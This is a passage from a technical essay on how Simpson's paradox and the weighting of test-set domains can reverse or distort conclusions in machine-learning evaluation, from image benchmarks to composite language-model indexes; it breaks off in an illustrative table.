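Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, examine metrics that divide one total by another. Accuracy divides the number of correct answers by the number of examples, which is the same for every model. Precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, has a denominator that depends on the model, as do the F1 score and BLEU, a common score for machine translation. Their concern is that training can improve a model's average score on single examples while worsening its score on the whole dataset.

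The same property allows a full reversal across domains. For one species, the F1 score is twice the number of photos in which the model correctly names the species, divided by the sum of two numbers: the photos that show the species and the photos in which the model names it. Consider two cameras that each have 100 photos of the species:

| | Photos in which the model names the species | Of these, correct | F1 |
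|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, camera 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Weaker model, camera 2 | 900 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Weaker model, both cameras | 960 | 160 | 0.28 |
| Stronger model, camera 1 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |
| Stronger model, camera 2 | 100 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Stronger model, both cameras | 200 | 91 | 0.46 |

From the weaker model to the stronger one, the F1 score falls at both cameras but rises from 0.28 to 0.46 overall. The weaker model raises many false alarms at camera 2, so that camera gets 86% of the weight in the model's overall score, compared with half for the stronger model. Both models label the same photos, but the weights differ because they depend on each model's answers.

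Reversals are harder to produce with worst-region accuracy because it is a minimum. If accuracy falls in every region, the lowest regional accuracy also falls. A full reversal is still possible when the domains are not regions but, for example, years. Suppose a satellite test set covers two regions in two years, with equal numbers of images in each combination. One model scores 50% in Africa and 60% in Asia in both years. A second model scores 40% in Africa and 90% in Asia in the first year, then 90% in Africa and 40% in Asia in the second. Its worst-region accuracy is 10 points lower than the first model's in each year. Over both years, however, it scores 65% in each region, so its worst-region accuracy is 65%, compared with 50% for the first model.

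### Families of models with different lines

The proof compares the same models in different domains, so it does not rule out a reversal when the groups are sets of models. Suppose two networks trained from scratch have ID accuracies of 60% and 70% and shifted accuracies of 50% and 48%, while two pretrained networks have ID accuracies of 80% and 90% and shifted accuracies of 62% and 60%. The slope is −0.2 within each family, but a line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.44. This can happen even if all four networks are evaluated on the same photos from a single camera.

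iWildCam has the ingredients for such a pattern, since Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch on both ID and shifted data and fell on a separate line. They did not report a falling trend in either family. The results of Teney and colleagues on Camelyon17 come closer, with a falling trend within nearly every network but none across all ten.

Alipourfard and colleagues describe a full reversal of this kind among Reddit users. Average comment length appears to fall over time, but it rises among users who joined in the same year. Early users write longer comments and make up a shrinking share of the total. Model families can have the same effect on a plot if one supplies most of the points at low ID accuracy and another supplies most of the points at high ID accuracy.

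### Whether the pool or the parts should guide a decision

When pooled data and their subgroups lead to different conclusions, the numbers alone do not show which to follow. Lindley and Novick illustrated this by using the same table for patients and for plants. For patients, it compares recovery with and without treatment among men and women. For plants, it compares how often a white and a black variety have a high yield among tall and short plants, with the white variety in place of the treated patients. The black variety does better among both tall and short plants, but 50% of all white plants have a high yield, compared with 40% of all black plants. A farmer should plant the white variety, but a doctor with the same numbers should not prescribe the treatment.

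The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains the difference in terms of cause and effect. A treatment does not change a patient's sex, but the patient's sex may influence whether the doctor prescribes it. Comparing men with men and women with women removes this influence. A plant's height, however, is partly a result of its variety. The white plants do better overall because more of them grow tall, and comparing plants of equal height would leave out this advantage. Pearl therefore rules out grouping by any characteristic that the action affects. The groups must also account for any common causes of the action and the outcome.

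Whether the rule applies depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, so the rule would seem to forbid comparing admissions within departments. But someone who wants to know whether departments discriminated must exclude the effect of that choice by comparing admissions within departments.

Pearl also argues that the paradox surprises people because they confuse observing an association with causing a change. An action that makes success more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as it does not change the sizes of the groups. Choosing one model over another usually meets this condition, because it does not change which photos come from which camera. The condition may fail once a model is in use. If a hospital responds to a better classifier by sending it more of the difficult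 slides, overall accuracy may fall from 82% to 62.4%, as in the example of different mixtures, even though the new classifier is more accurate on both easy and hard slides.

Others reject the view that the paradox is always about causes. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay give examples with colored poker chips in hats and marbles in bags, where reversals are surprising although no one thinks a hat's color causes a chip's color. They attribute the surprise to an expectation that the whole will behave like its parts. In a survey reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% of university students recognized that an inequality between ratios can hold in each of two groups and fail in the total. Dong, Cai and Zhao consider it somewhat ad hoc to require a real Simpson's paradox to be causal.

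The disagreement matters less for decisions. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay agree that deciding what to do requires causal considerations, but they add that either table can be the right one to use, depending on the question. A farmer who can only get short plants should choose the black variety, even though the white one is better for a farmer who can get both kinds.

In an accuracy plot, the choice between pooled and per-domain accuracy likewise depends on the decision. Pooled accuracy is the right guide to choosing a model for someone whose images come from all domains in the same proportions as the test set. A hospital that will use the model only on its own slides needs the accuracy on slides like its own. These two guides can favor different models without either being wrong, just as a drug can have a positive average effect and still harm some patients. An average effect is a real property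 of the population it describes, although the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober called such effects a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The error is to apply an average effect to a different population.

The type of pretraining affects both ID and shifted accuracy, so a line through all models mixes its effect with that of other changes. Developers who want to predict what longer training will do to a pretrained network should compare versions of pretrained networks. Comparing models with and without pretraining is more relevant if they are deciding whether to use pretraining at all.

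### Which domains to compare

Almost any test set can be divided so that a better model appears to do worse in most of its parts. Suppose a weaker model labels 70% of 10,000 test images correctly and a stronger one labels 75% correctly. The stronger model gets 1,000 images right that the weaker one gets wrong, and 500 wrong that the weaker one gets right. On the other 8,500 images, both models are right or both are wrong.

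Someone who knows these results could form 500 domains of 18 images, each with one image that the stronger model lost and 17 on which the two models' outcomes agree. The 1,000 images that the stronger model gained would form one more domain. Accuracy would then fall by 5.6 points in 500 of the 501 domains. It could not fall in all of them, but the number of domains where it fell would reflect how the images were divided more than how the models differ. Domains are more informative if researchers define them before seeing the results and use characteristics that matter to users, such as the hospital or the year. Subsets found by searching the results need separate evidence.

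Domains should also not depend on a model's answers. For example, researchers might group images by how confident each model is in its label. Suppose a weaker model is confident about 50% of the images, with 95% accuracy on those and 55% on the rest. A stronger model is confident about 80% of the images, with 93% accuracy on those and 50% on the rest. Accuracy is lower for the stronger model in both groups, but its overall accuracy is higher, at 84.4% compared with 75%. This reversal occurs even though both models are tested on the same images, because the stronger model places more of them in the high-confidence group.

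Scores on the verbal SAT, an American college admission test, show the same effect. The average rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but it fell within each group of students with the same high school grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to more generous grading. When some of the best B students became A students, the average could fall in both groups even though no student did worse.

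Overlapping groups cause a different problem. Suppose every photo in a test set is blurred, taken at night, or both. A stronger model gets 60 more of the only-blurred photos right, 60 more of the only-night photos, and 100 fewer of the photos that are both. It therefore gets 40 fewer blurred photos right and 40 fewer night photos right, but 20 more photos right overall. The proof does not apply because the groups count the photos with both problems twice.

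A reversal is also less surprising when there are more ways to divide the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which less than 3% of random tables with two groups showed a Simpson's paradox. But datasets often record many characteristics, and each offers another way to divide the data. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) searched real datasets for reversals across many characteristics and found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of them were redundant. This happens, for example, when two characteristics divide the records in the same way. If each hospital in a test set uses its own scanner, a decline at one hospital and a decline on its scanner are the same finding.

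## How the make-up of the test set shapes the conclusion

The weight of each domain in a pooled test set usually depends on how many examples its source supplied, rather than on how often users will encounter that domain. Changing these weights can change the size of an accuracy drop, the slope of the pooled trend and which model scores best, even though every model's accuracy in each domain stays the same.

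### Where the weights come from

Koh and colleagues report that the number of photos per camera in the whole iWildCam dataset ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. In a test set of 42,791 photos, a camera with 8,494 photos would have a weight of about 20% in the aggregate accuracy, and one with 194 would have a weight below 0.5%.

The researchers assigned cameras to the parts of the benchmark at random, but accuracy still differed between parts. Models trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 62.7% on photos from one set of 32 new cameras and 71.6% on photos from the 48 test cameras. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to photos without any animal, which were less common in the 32-camera set.

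The weights also affect the measured accuracy drop on the FMoW satellite images. The figures below, from Koh and colleagues, are averages over three training runs. The last row, calculated from the others, weights each region equally.

| Region | Images before 2013 (ID) | Images from 2016 on (shifted) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
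| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 |
| Regions weighted equally | 63.5% | 51.6% | 11.9 |

Africa and Oceania have the fewest images. The accuracies imply that Africa supplies only about 11% of the later test images, so its 36.8-point fall has little effect on the average. If all regions had equal weight, the average drop would be almost twice as large.

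CivilComments, another dataset in the same collection, contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. Its domains are comments that mention particular identities. The test set has 133,782 comments:

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share of the test set | Share of these that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 16,449 | 12.3% | 14% |
| Male | 14,295 | 10.7% | 15% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 10.0% | 9% |
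| White | 7,969 | 6.0% | 28% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 5.2% | 23% |
| Black | 4,872 | 3.6% | 32% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 3.3% | 27% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 2.6% | 15% |

The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. At least 46% of the comments mention none of the eight, so pooled accuracy depends heavily on comments outside all the groups. Sample size also partly determined how the groups were defined. Koh and colleagues merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other identities into "other religions" to get a larger group, and left out mental illness because it had too few comments.

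The developers balanced the classes in the Camelyon17 tissue slides so that half the patches contain tumor, which means slides with larger tumors tend to supply more patches. They also chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. Ordinary models averaged 70.3% accuracy there and 84.9% at another new hospital, but part of this gap arises because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the other hospital was highest.

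### Three versions of ImageNet-V2

The rebuilt ImageNet test set shows how much the selection of images can matter even when they all come from the same source. Recht and colleagues collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr and showed them to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a named class, such as "goldfish". At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

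The researchers built three test sets from this pool, each with ten images per class for the 1,000 classes, and removed wrongly labeled images by hand. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original test set. Images in the original set had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

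| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy, points | Change in top-5 accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Accuracy differs by about 14 points across the three sets, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet from 2012 and networks tuned to match it. In the difficulty model that Recht and colleagues proposed, the sets have different mean difficulties. The points for each set lay close to a straight line, so a good fit does not show which accuracy level is right.

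The matched set became the standard ImageNet-V2 because its selection frequencies were closest to those of the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that the two sets were not as closely matched as they seemed. Ten workers give a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. The original images had already been filtered, whereas the Flickr pool probably contained many more doubtful ones. If 75% of ten workers selected a Flickr image, that score is therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an original image.

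They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one with coins that always land heads and one with fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, the two piles look identical. Another ten flips would show the difference.

In a simplified version of their theory, the matched set is itself a mixture. If n workers judge each image, the true selection frequencies in the matched set follow

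n/(n + α + β) × (original distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (Flickr distribution),

where α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the Flickr pool. With α = β = 2, the values that Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, ten workers would give a set that is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the second share would fall to 9%.

To test the idea, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched ones, so the matched set, which had appeared to be two points ahead, was 4.5 points behind. Both figures are higher than the earlier ones, probably because the new study admitted only workers with a good record. But the bias also appeared in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five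 of the original judgments per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their theory predicts.

They then estimated how accurate models would be on the new images if those had the original set's selection frequencies. This is a reweighting in which the domains are groups of images with the same frequency:

adjusted accuracy = sum over frequencies of (accuracy on new images with that frequency) × (share of original images with that frequency).

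| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with the frequencies measured by 40 workers | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for the noise that remains (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Reweighting with a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The slope of the line on the percentage scale also fell, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of one is still not evidence of overfitting to the old test images, but the better models' apparent extra gain may have come from the selection of images.

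The last estimate depends on the curves that Engstrom and colleagues assumed for the true frequencies, although varying the number of parameters in those curves made little difference. Accounting for two other biases could shrink the remaining drop. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The original images also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones passed only one. Neither group attributes most of the drop to overfitting, but they disagree about whether the matched images were as easy to recognize as the original ones.

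The images differ in more than selection frequency. Workers in the original collection process confirmed a proposed label without seeing the other classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people label 10,000 of the original test images in more detail and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. Accuracy on these images was roughly 10 points lower, so leaving them out would raise overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The gap almost disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the image as correct. The share of multi-object images in a test set therefore affects measured accuracy, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule.

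### What reweighting can do to the slope

On the percentage scale, the right weights can give the pool any slope between the smallest and the largest domain slope. Only the two domains at the extremes are needed. If their slopes are b_min and b_max, the pool has slope b when the share of the domain with slope b_min is

(b_max − b) / (b_max − b_min).

An invented test set of 10,000 animal photos shows the range. It has 7,000 photos from forest, 2,000 from grassland and 1,000 from desert. If x is a model's ID accuracy in percent, its accuracy is x − 5 in the forest, 40 + 0.3x in the grassland and 136 − 0.8x in the desert. The table gives pooled accuracy for three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%:

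| Forest / grassland / desert weights | Model at 70% | Model at 80% | Model at 90% | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 65% | 75% | 85% | 1.00 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 (number of photos) | 65.7% | 72.5% | 79.3% | 0.68 |
| Equal | 68.7% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 0.17 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 0 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 (a desert reserve) | 72.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% | −0.29 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 80% | 72% | 64% | −0.80 |

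There are 66 ways to divide the weights among the three domains in steps of 10 percentage points. The pooled trend rises in 43 of them, is flat in one and falls in 22. Different mixtures can also have the same slope. A test set with only grassland photos has a slope of 0.3, and so does one with 61% forest and 39% desert photos.

Weighting by the number of photos makes full use of the data, because every photo counts the same. But the resulting slope describes this particular collection, and it would be different if the photographers had spent another month in the desert.

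Several researchers weight sources equally so that the largest doesn't dominate. For GlobalWheat, a dataset of wheat field images in their collection, Koh and colleagues average accuracy over imaging sessions because some sessions have many more images than others. *Pretrain Where?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, uses the same number of examples from each continent in its worldwide test sets.

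Equal weighting still depends on the choice of domains, however. Splitting the forest photos into two equal domains would give forest half the total weight and raise the equal-weight slope from 0.17 to 0.375. *OT on the Map* (2026), for example, divides FMoW by country instead of continent because conditions vary so much within a continent, and keeps the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. If all 25 had equal weight, a continent's influence would depend on how many of its countries were included.

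Deployment weights are the shares of each domain that a user expects to meet, such as the 10%, 30% and 60% for the desert reserve. Only these weights give the average accuracy that the user can expect, provided that accuracy within each domain stays the same. They have two drawbacks. No weighting can represent a domain that is missing from the test set, and a large weight on a small domain makes the result less precise. The sampling variance of a reweighted accuracy is

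sum of q_d² × y_d(1 − y_d) / n_d,

where q_d is the domain's weight, y_d the model's accuracy there and n_d the number of photos. For the middle model, the standard error is 0.44 points with the weights by number of photos and 0.91 points with the reserve's weights, because most of the weight then rests on 1,000 photos.

### Predicting accuracy at one place

Suppose the desert reserve wants to know how accurate the strongest of the three models will be in its desert areas. The line fitted to the whole test set predicts 79.3% for the model's ID accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy in the desert is 64%. For the weakest model, the line's prediction is too low, at 65.7% compared with an actual accuracy of 80%.

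The errors can be large on real data too. Koh and colleagues' models averaged 53.0% on the later FMoW images, which is 20.7 points higher than their accuracy in Africa. Accuracy was also below the average, at 48.1%, on images from 2017, the last year in the test set.

### Choosing between two models

Now suppose that two more models, U and V, both have an ID accuracy of 80%. A line through the pooled results predicts the same accuracy for both, but they do well in different places:

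| | Forest | Grassland | Desert | Weighted by number of photos | Equal weights | Desert reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model U | 77% | 62% | 66% | 72.9% | 68.3% | 65.9% |
| Model V | 73% | 66% | 78% | 72.1% | 72.3% | 73.9% |

U ranks above V on the test set as collected but below it under the other two weightings. If the ratio of forest to grassland photos stays the same, V overtakes U once desert photos make up about 16% of the test set. The actual share was 10%, so a fairly small change in the collection would have reversed the ranking.

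Koh and colleagues report a similar change on iWildCam. They compared ordinary training with CORAL, which makes a network's internal features more alike across cameras. Ordinary training was 2.4 points more accurate on the 32 validation cameras, but CORAL was 1.7 points more accurate on the 48 test cameras. These gaps are no larger than the differences between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain on both sets.

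On CivilComments, ordinary models had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% in their worst group. Each group consists of the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one identity. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training lowered the average to 89.8% and raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The toxic groups each make up between 0.4% and 1.7% of the test set. A gain of 13.2 points in one of them would add at most about 0.2 points to the average, so the ordinary models would rank higher in an evaluation by average accuracy.

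### Effective robustness

Researchers also use the line to judge whether a training method makes models better at handling shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but that may only reflect its higher ID accuracy. They therefore define effective robustness as

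ρ(f) = (shifted accuracy of model f) − β(ID accuracy of model f),

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to ordinary models, after stretching the axes with logits, which have much the same effect as probits. A model above the line has positive effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted the line to the 78 that had no special training for robustness. On four test sets collected differently from ImageNet, few robustness methods helped. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were some trained on much more data. Three of these had an effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, but another model trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

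Effective robustness can be positive even when a method lowers a model's shifted accuracy. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to images averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency between video frames. But for one common type of network, such training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes.

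The make-up of the test set affects both parts of the definition, since it changes the model's shifted accuracy and the line. If the line is a least-squares fit on the percentage scale, these effects combine simply. The predictions of the pooled line are weighted averages of the domain lines' predictions, so

pooled ρ = q₁ρ₁ + q₂ρ₂ + … + q_D ρ_D.

If reweighting moves all models up or down by the same amount, effective robustness stays the same. It changes only when a method helps more in some domains than in others, as with models U and V. Measured against the line through the three ordinary models, U's effective robustness is +2 in the forest, −2 in the grassland and −6 in the desert. V's values are −2, +2 and +6.

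| Weights | Line's prediction | ρ of model U | ρ of model V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of photos | 72.5% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Equal | 70.3% | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Desert reserve | 69.9% | −4.0 | +4.0 |

Researchers using the first weighting would conclude that the method behind U improves robustness and the method behind V harms it. The other weightings support the opposite conclusion. Published gains are often only one or two points, so a modest difference between domains can reverse their sign. Taori and colleagues warn that for other shifts the line may follow a different trend or depend on more than ID accuracy.

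### Composite indexes in 2026

Companies and research groups now rank language models with indexes that pool whole benchmarks, so the benchmarks play the part of domains. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the weights for one widely used index from a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, each with a weight of 25%. The numbers of questions are very different:

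| Category | Weight in the index | Number of questions or tasks | Weight if every question counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | 848 | 16.4% |
| Coding | 25% | 198 | 3.8% |
| Science | 25% | 110 | 2.1% |
| General | 25% | 4,000 | 77.6% |

Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than an older one on every general evaluation, 10 points lower on every coding evaluation, and the same on the rest. The index would not change, while an average over all questions would rise by 7.4 points. Choosing the weights keeps one large question set from determining the result, but the choice is still a judgment about what matters.

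The scale of each part also affects its influence on the index. The AA-Briefcase evaluation produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from comparisons between pairs of models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. Because the evaluation has a weight of 15%, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the evaluation's influence without changing its official weight.

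The make-up also changes over time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 of its index. Version 5.0.1 omits evaluations that supplied 54% of that index, including the one with the largest weight, 20%, and replaces several others with newer or harder versions. Because the mixtures differ, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. These resemble deployment weights, although the company rather than the user sets them.

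The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks without choosing weights. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index built from 41 benchmarks, using a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, on a scale that puts the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For two benchmarks of equal difficulty, it gives these expected scores:

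| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point gain in capability corresponds to 20 more points on WeirdML and 47 more on ARC-AGI. By the formula, a stronger model going from 165 to 170 gains about 5 points on WeirdML but only 1 on ARC-AGI, which is nearly solved by then. Gains in a plain average of the two scores would therefore come mostly from ARC-AGI at first and from WeirdML later. In Epoch AI's index, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability also depends on the model. It is greatest where the model scores near 50%, and greater for benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise.

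Epoch AI allows only positive slopes in its index, so every benchmark's expected score must rise with capability. If stronger models did worse on one of the 41 benchmarks, the index could not show this reversal, and the low scores would count as noise around a rising or nearly flat curve.

The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* adds human results to the data and argues against using a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. No single order of difficulty fits both, so the post gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

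Progress can differ between parts even within one kind of task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities and compares recent models on each. GPT-6-Astra ranks first outright in 11 of them, but it does worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on color perception and on matching abstract concepts to images. Qwen-3.8-Max does worse than Seed-Evolving on counting. Before the researchers added GPT-6-Astra, the 2,876 questions included 461 that none of the eight models answered correctly in any of three attempts. These questions add nothing to the pooled slope across those eight models, so a test set with fewer of them would show faster progress.

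## Single examples and searched-out subsets where better models do worse

The smallest domain is a single example. In a test set of n images, each image has weight 1/n, so on the percentage scale the slope of the pooled trend is the average of the n image slopes. That average can be positive even if better models do worse on many of the images. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) measured the trend of each image separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched existing benchmarks for large sets of examples on which better models do worse.

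### Accuracy profiles

A single model labels an image either correctly or incorrectly, so measuring a trend for one image requires many models. Kaplun and colleagues train the same type of network many times from different random starting points and test each network repeatedly during training. At each level p of overall test accuracy, they estimate the share of networks that label the image correctly. Plotting this share against p gives the image's accuracy profile. For CIFAR-10, they trained each type of network 50 times, each time on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, they trained three types of network ten times each.

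If the images come from the ID test set, their profiles must average to p at every value of p, because p is the average accuracy over all the images. Their slopes therefore average to 1. If a tenth of the images had a slope of −1, the others would need an average slope of about 1.22.

The variety appears only at the finest level. When the researchers plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against ImageNet accuracy, they found the usual clean trend. It remained clean when they kept only the dog classes, although networks with equal overall accuracy could in principle have differed a lot on dogs. Single images behaved much less uniformly, and the researchers sorted them into four kinds:

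| Kind of image | Accuracy on the image as overall accuracy rises |
|---|---|
| Easy | Near 100% even for weak networks |
| Hard | Near 0% even for strong networks |
| Compatible | Close to overall accuracy throughout |
| Non-monotone | Falls over part of the range |

To separate the kinds, they compute a non-monotonicity score for each profile A(p):

score = integral from 0 to 1 of max(0, −A′(p)) dp,

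where A′(p) is the slope at p. The score adds up all the drops and ignores the rises. An image with a score above 0.1 counts as non-monotone, and the researchers assign every other image to whichever of three template profiles it is closest to: always 1, always 0, or equal to p. A profile that rises from 20% to 70%, drops to 50% and then rises to 90% has a score of 0.2. It counts as non-monotone even though the best networks do far better on the image than the weakest, so the share of non-monotone images is not the share with a falling overall trend.

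Kaplun and colleagues found noticeable non-monotonicity in a significant fraction of the images in standard datasets. The proportions of each kind of image were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Compatible images were common in ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but less common among artistic depictions, sketches and ImageNet-A photos.

### Why accuracy falls on a particular image

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers also plot the average probability that the networks give to each possible label. One ImageNet photo, officially labeled "Dalmatian", shows a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Weaker networks detect only the dog. More accurate networks also recognize the ball, which leads them to choose a different label, and the test counts their answer as wrong. Tsipras and colleagues showed with more detailed labels that such photos are common in ImageNet.

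On other images, confidence drops temporarily as networks improve. Weak networks classify one photo of corn cobs as a honeycomb. Somewhat better networks can rule out the honeycomb but are not yet confident that the photo shows corn. The same ability to use the whole image can also help better networks. On a photo of a coffee mug decorated with a Dalmatian, the drawing misleads the weaker networks, but the stronger ones identify the mug.

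Kaplun and colleagues prove that falling profiles, where better models do worse on an image, are impossible in the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, where more skill helps on every image. They prove a similar result for ideal Bayesian learners, which start from correct assumptions and update them by the rules of probability. They suggest that falling profiles may therefore be a sign that current training is suboptimal. The problem may also be possible to fix, because weaker networks already get these images right.

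However, the Bayesian proof averages over the labels an image might have, and a test set contains only one of them. Suppose 60% of people would label a photo "soccer ball" and 40% "Dalmatian". An ideal learner might begin by guessing evenly between the two and end by always answering "soccer ball", which raises its expected accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the test set labels the photo "Dalmatian", the learner's measured accuracy on it falls from 50% to 0%. Ambiguous images can therefore have falling profiles even if nothing is wrong with the training.

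### Noise in single examples

Chance can also make a better model look worse on an example. Suppose 80% of the networks produced by a training procedure label a certain image correctly. If we train two networks this way, there is a 16% chance that the first is right and the second wrong. On a test set of such images, the second network would seem worse on 16% of them, even though both were trained the same way.

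Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, warn that counting the examples on which a larger model fails and a smaller one succeeds is flawed because the results are noisy. To average out the noise, they pretrained ten language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times. They still found that larger models are worse on some examples. Examples that improved from the mini to the medium size also tended to improve from medium to large, so trends on single examples are partly stable.

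The same caution applies to accuracy profiles. The standard error of accuracy on one image can reach 7 percentage points with 50 training runs and 16 with ten. Because the non-monotonicity score counts drops but not rises, noise tends to increase it, so some of the ImageNet images may exceed the threshold of 0.1 by chance.

### CIFAR-10-Neg

When Kaplun and colleagues pretrained networks on a small-image version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the non-monotonicity in the profiles almost disappeared, and most CIFAR-10 test images became compatible. Two types of network had similar profiles if both or neither were pretrained. Pretrained and non-pretrained networks of the same type had very different profiles, even at equal overall accuracy.

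The researchers then built a test set of images that models tend to classify less accurately as their overall accuracy rises. They drew the images from the test set of CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Mislabeled images would also show this trend, so they kept only images whose labels matched the predictions of a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, used them to compute each image's non-monotonicity score, and selected the 100 highest-scoring images in each class. These 1,000 images form CIFAR-10-Neg. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg drops by almost 20 points.

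This drop could partly reflect noise in the networks used to select the images, but DenseNet-121 networks, which were not used in the selection, showed the same pattern. The images therefore share something that lowers the accuracy of more than one type of network. They would still be hard to notice in a mixed test set. If they made up a tenth of it, and accuracy on the rest rose point for point with CIFAR-10 accuracy, pooled accuracy would still rise by 16 points.

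For pretrained networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10. For CLIP models, this is partly a result of the selection, which kept only images that a CLIP model classified correctly. The rising trend for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet is better evidence. Whether a trend falls depends on the models as well as the images, as with the two sets of classifiers in the earlier shortcut example.

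### How OODSelect searches for a falling subset

CIFAR-10-Neg is small, and its makers designed it so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse on it. Salaudeen and colleagues asked how much of an ordinary benchmark shows the same trend. For each dataset, their method, OODSelect, starts with between 710 and 4,200 models trained on the same ID data. These range from AlexNet to vision transformers for images and from BERT to GPT-2 for text. The researchers measure each model's ID accuracy and record its results on the shifted examples in a correctness matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each example, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong.

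The following invented matrix has three models and eight images, A to H:

| Model's ID accuracy | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | All eight images | G and H | E to H | C and E to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
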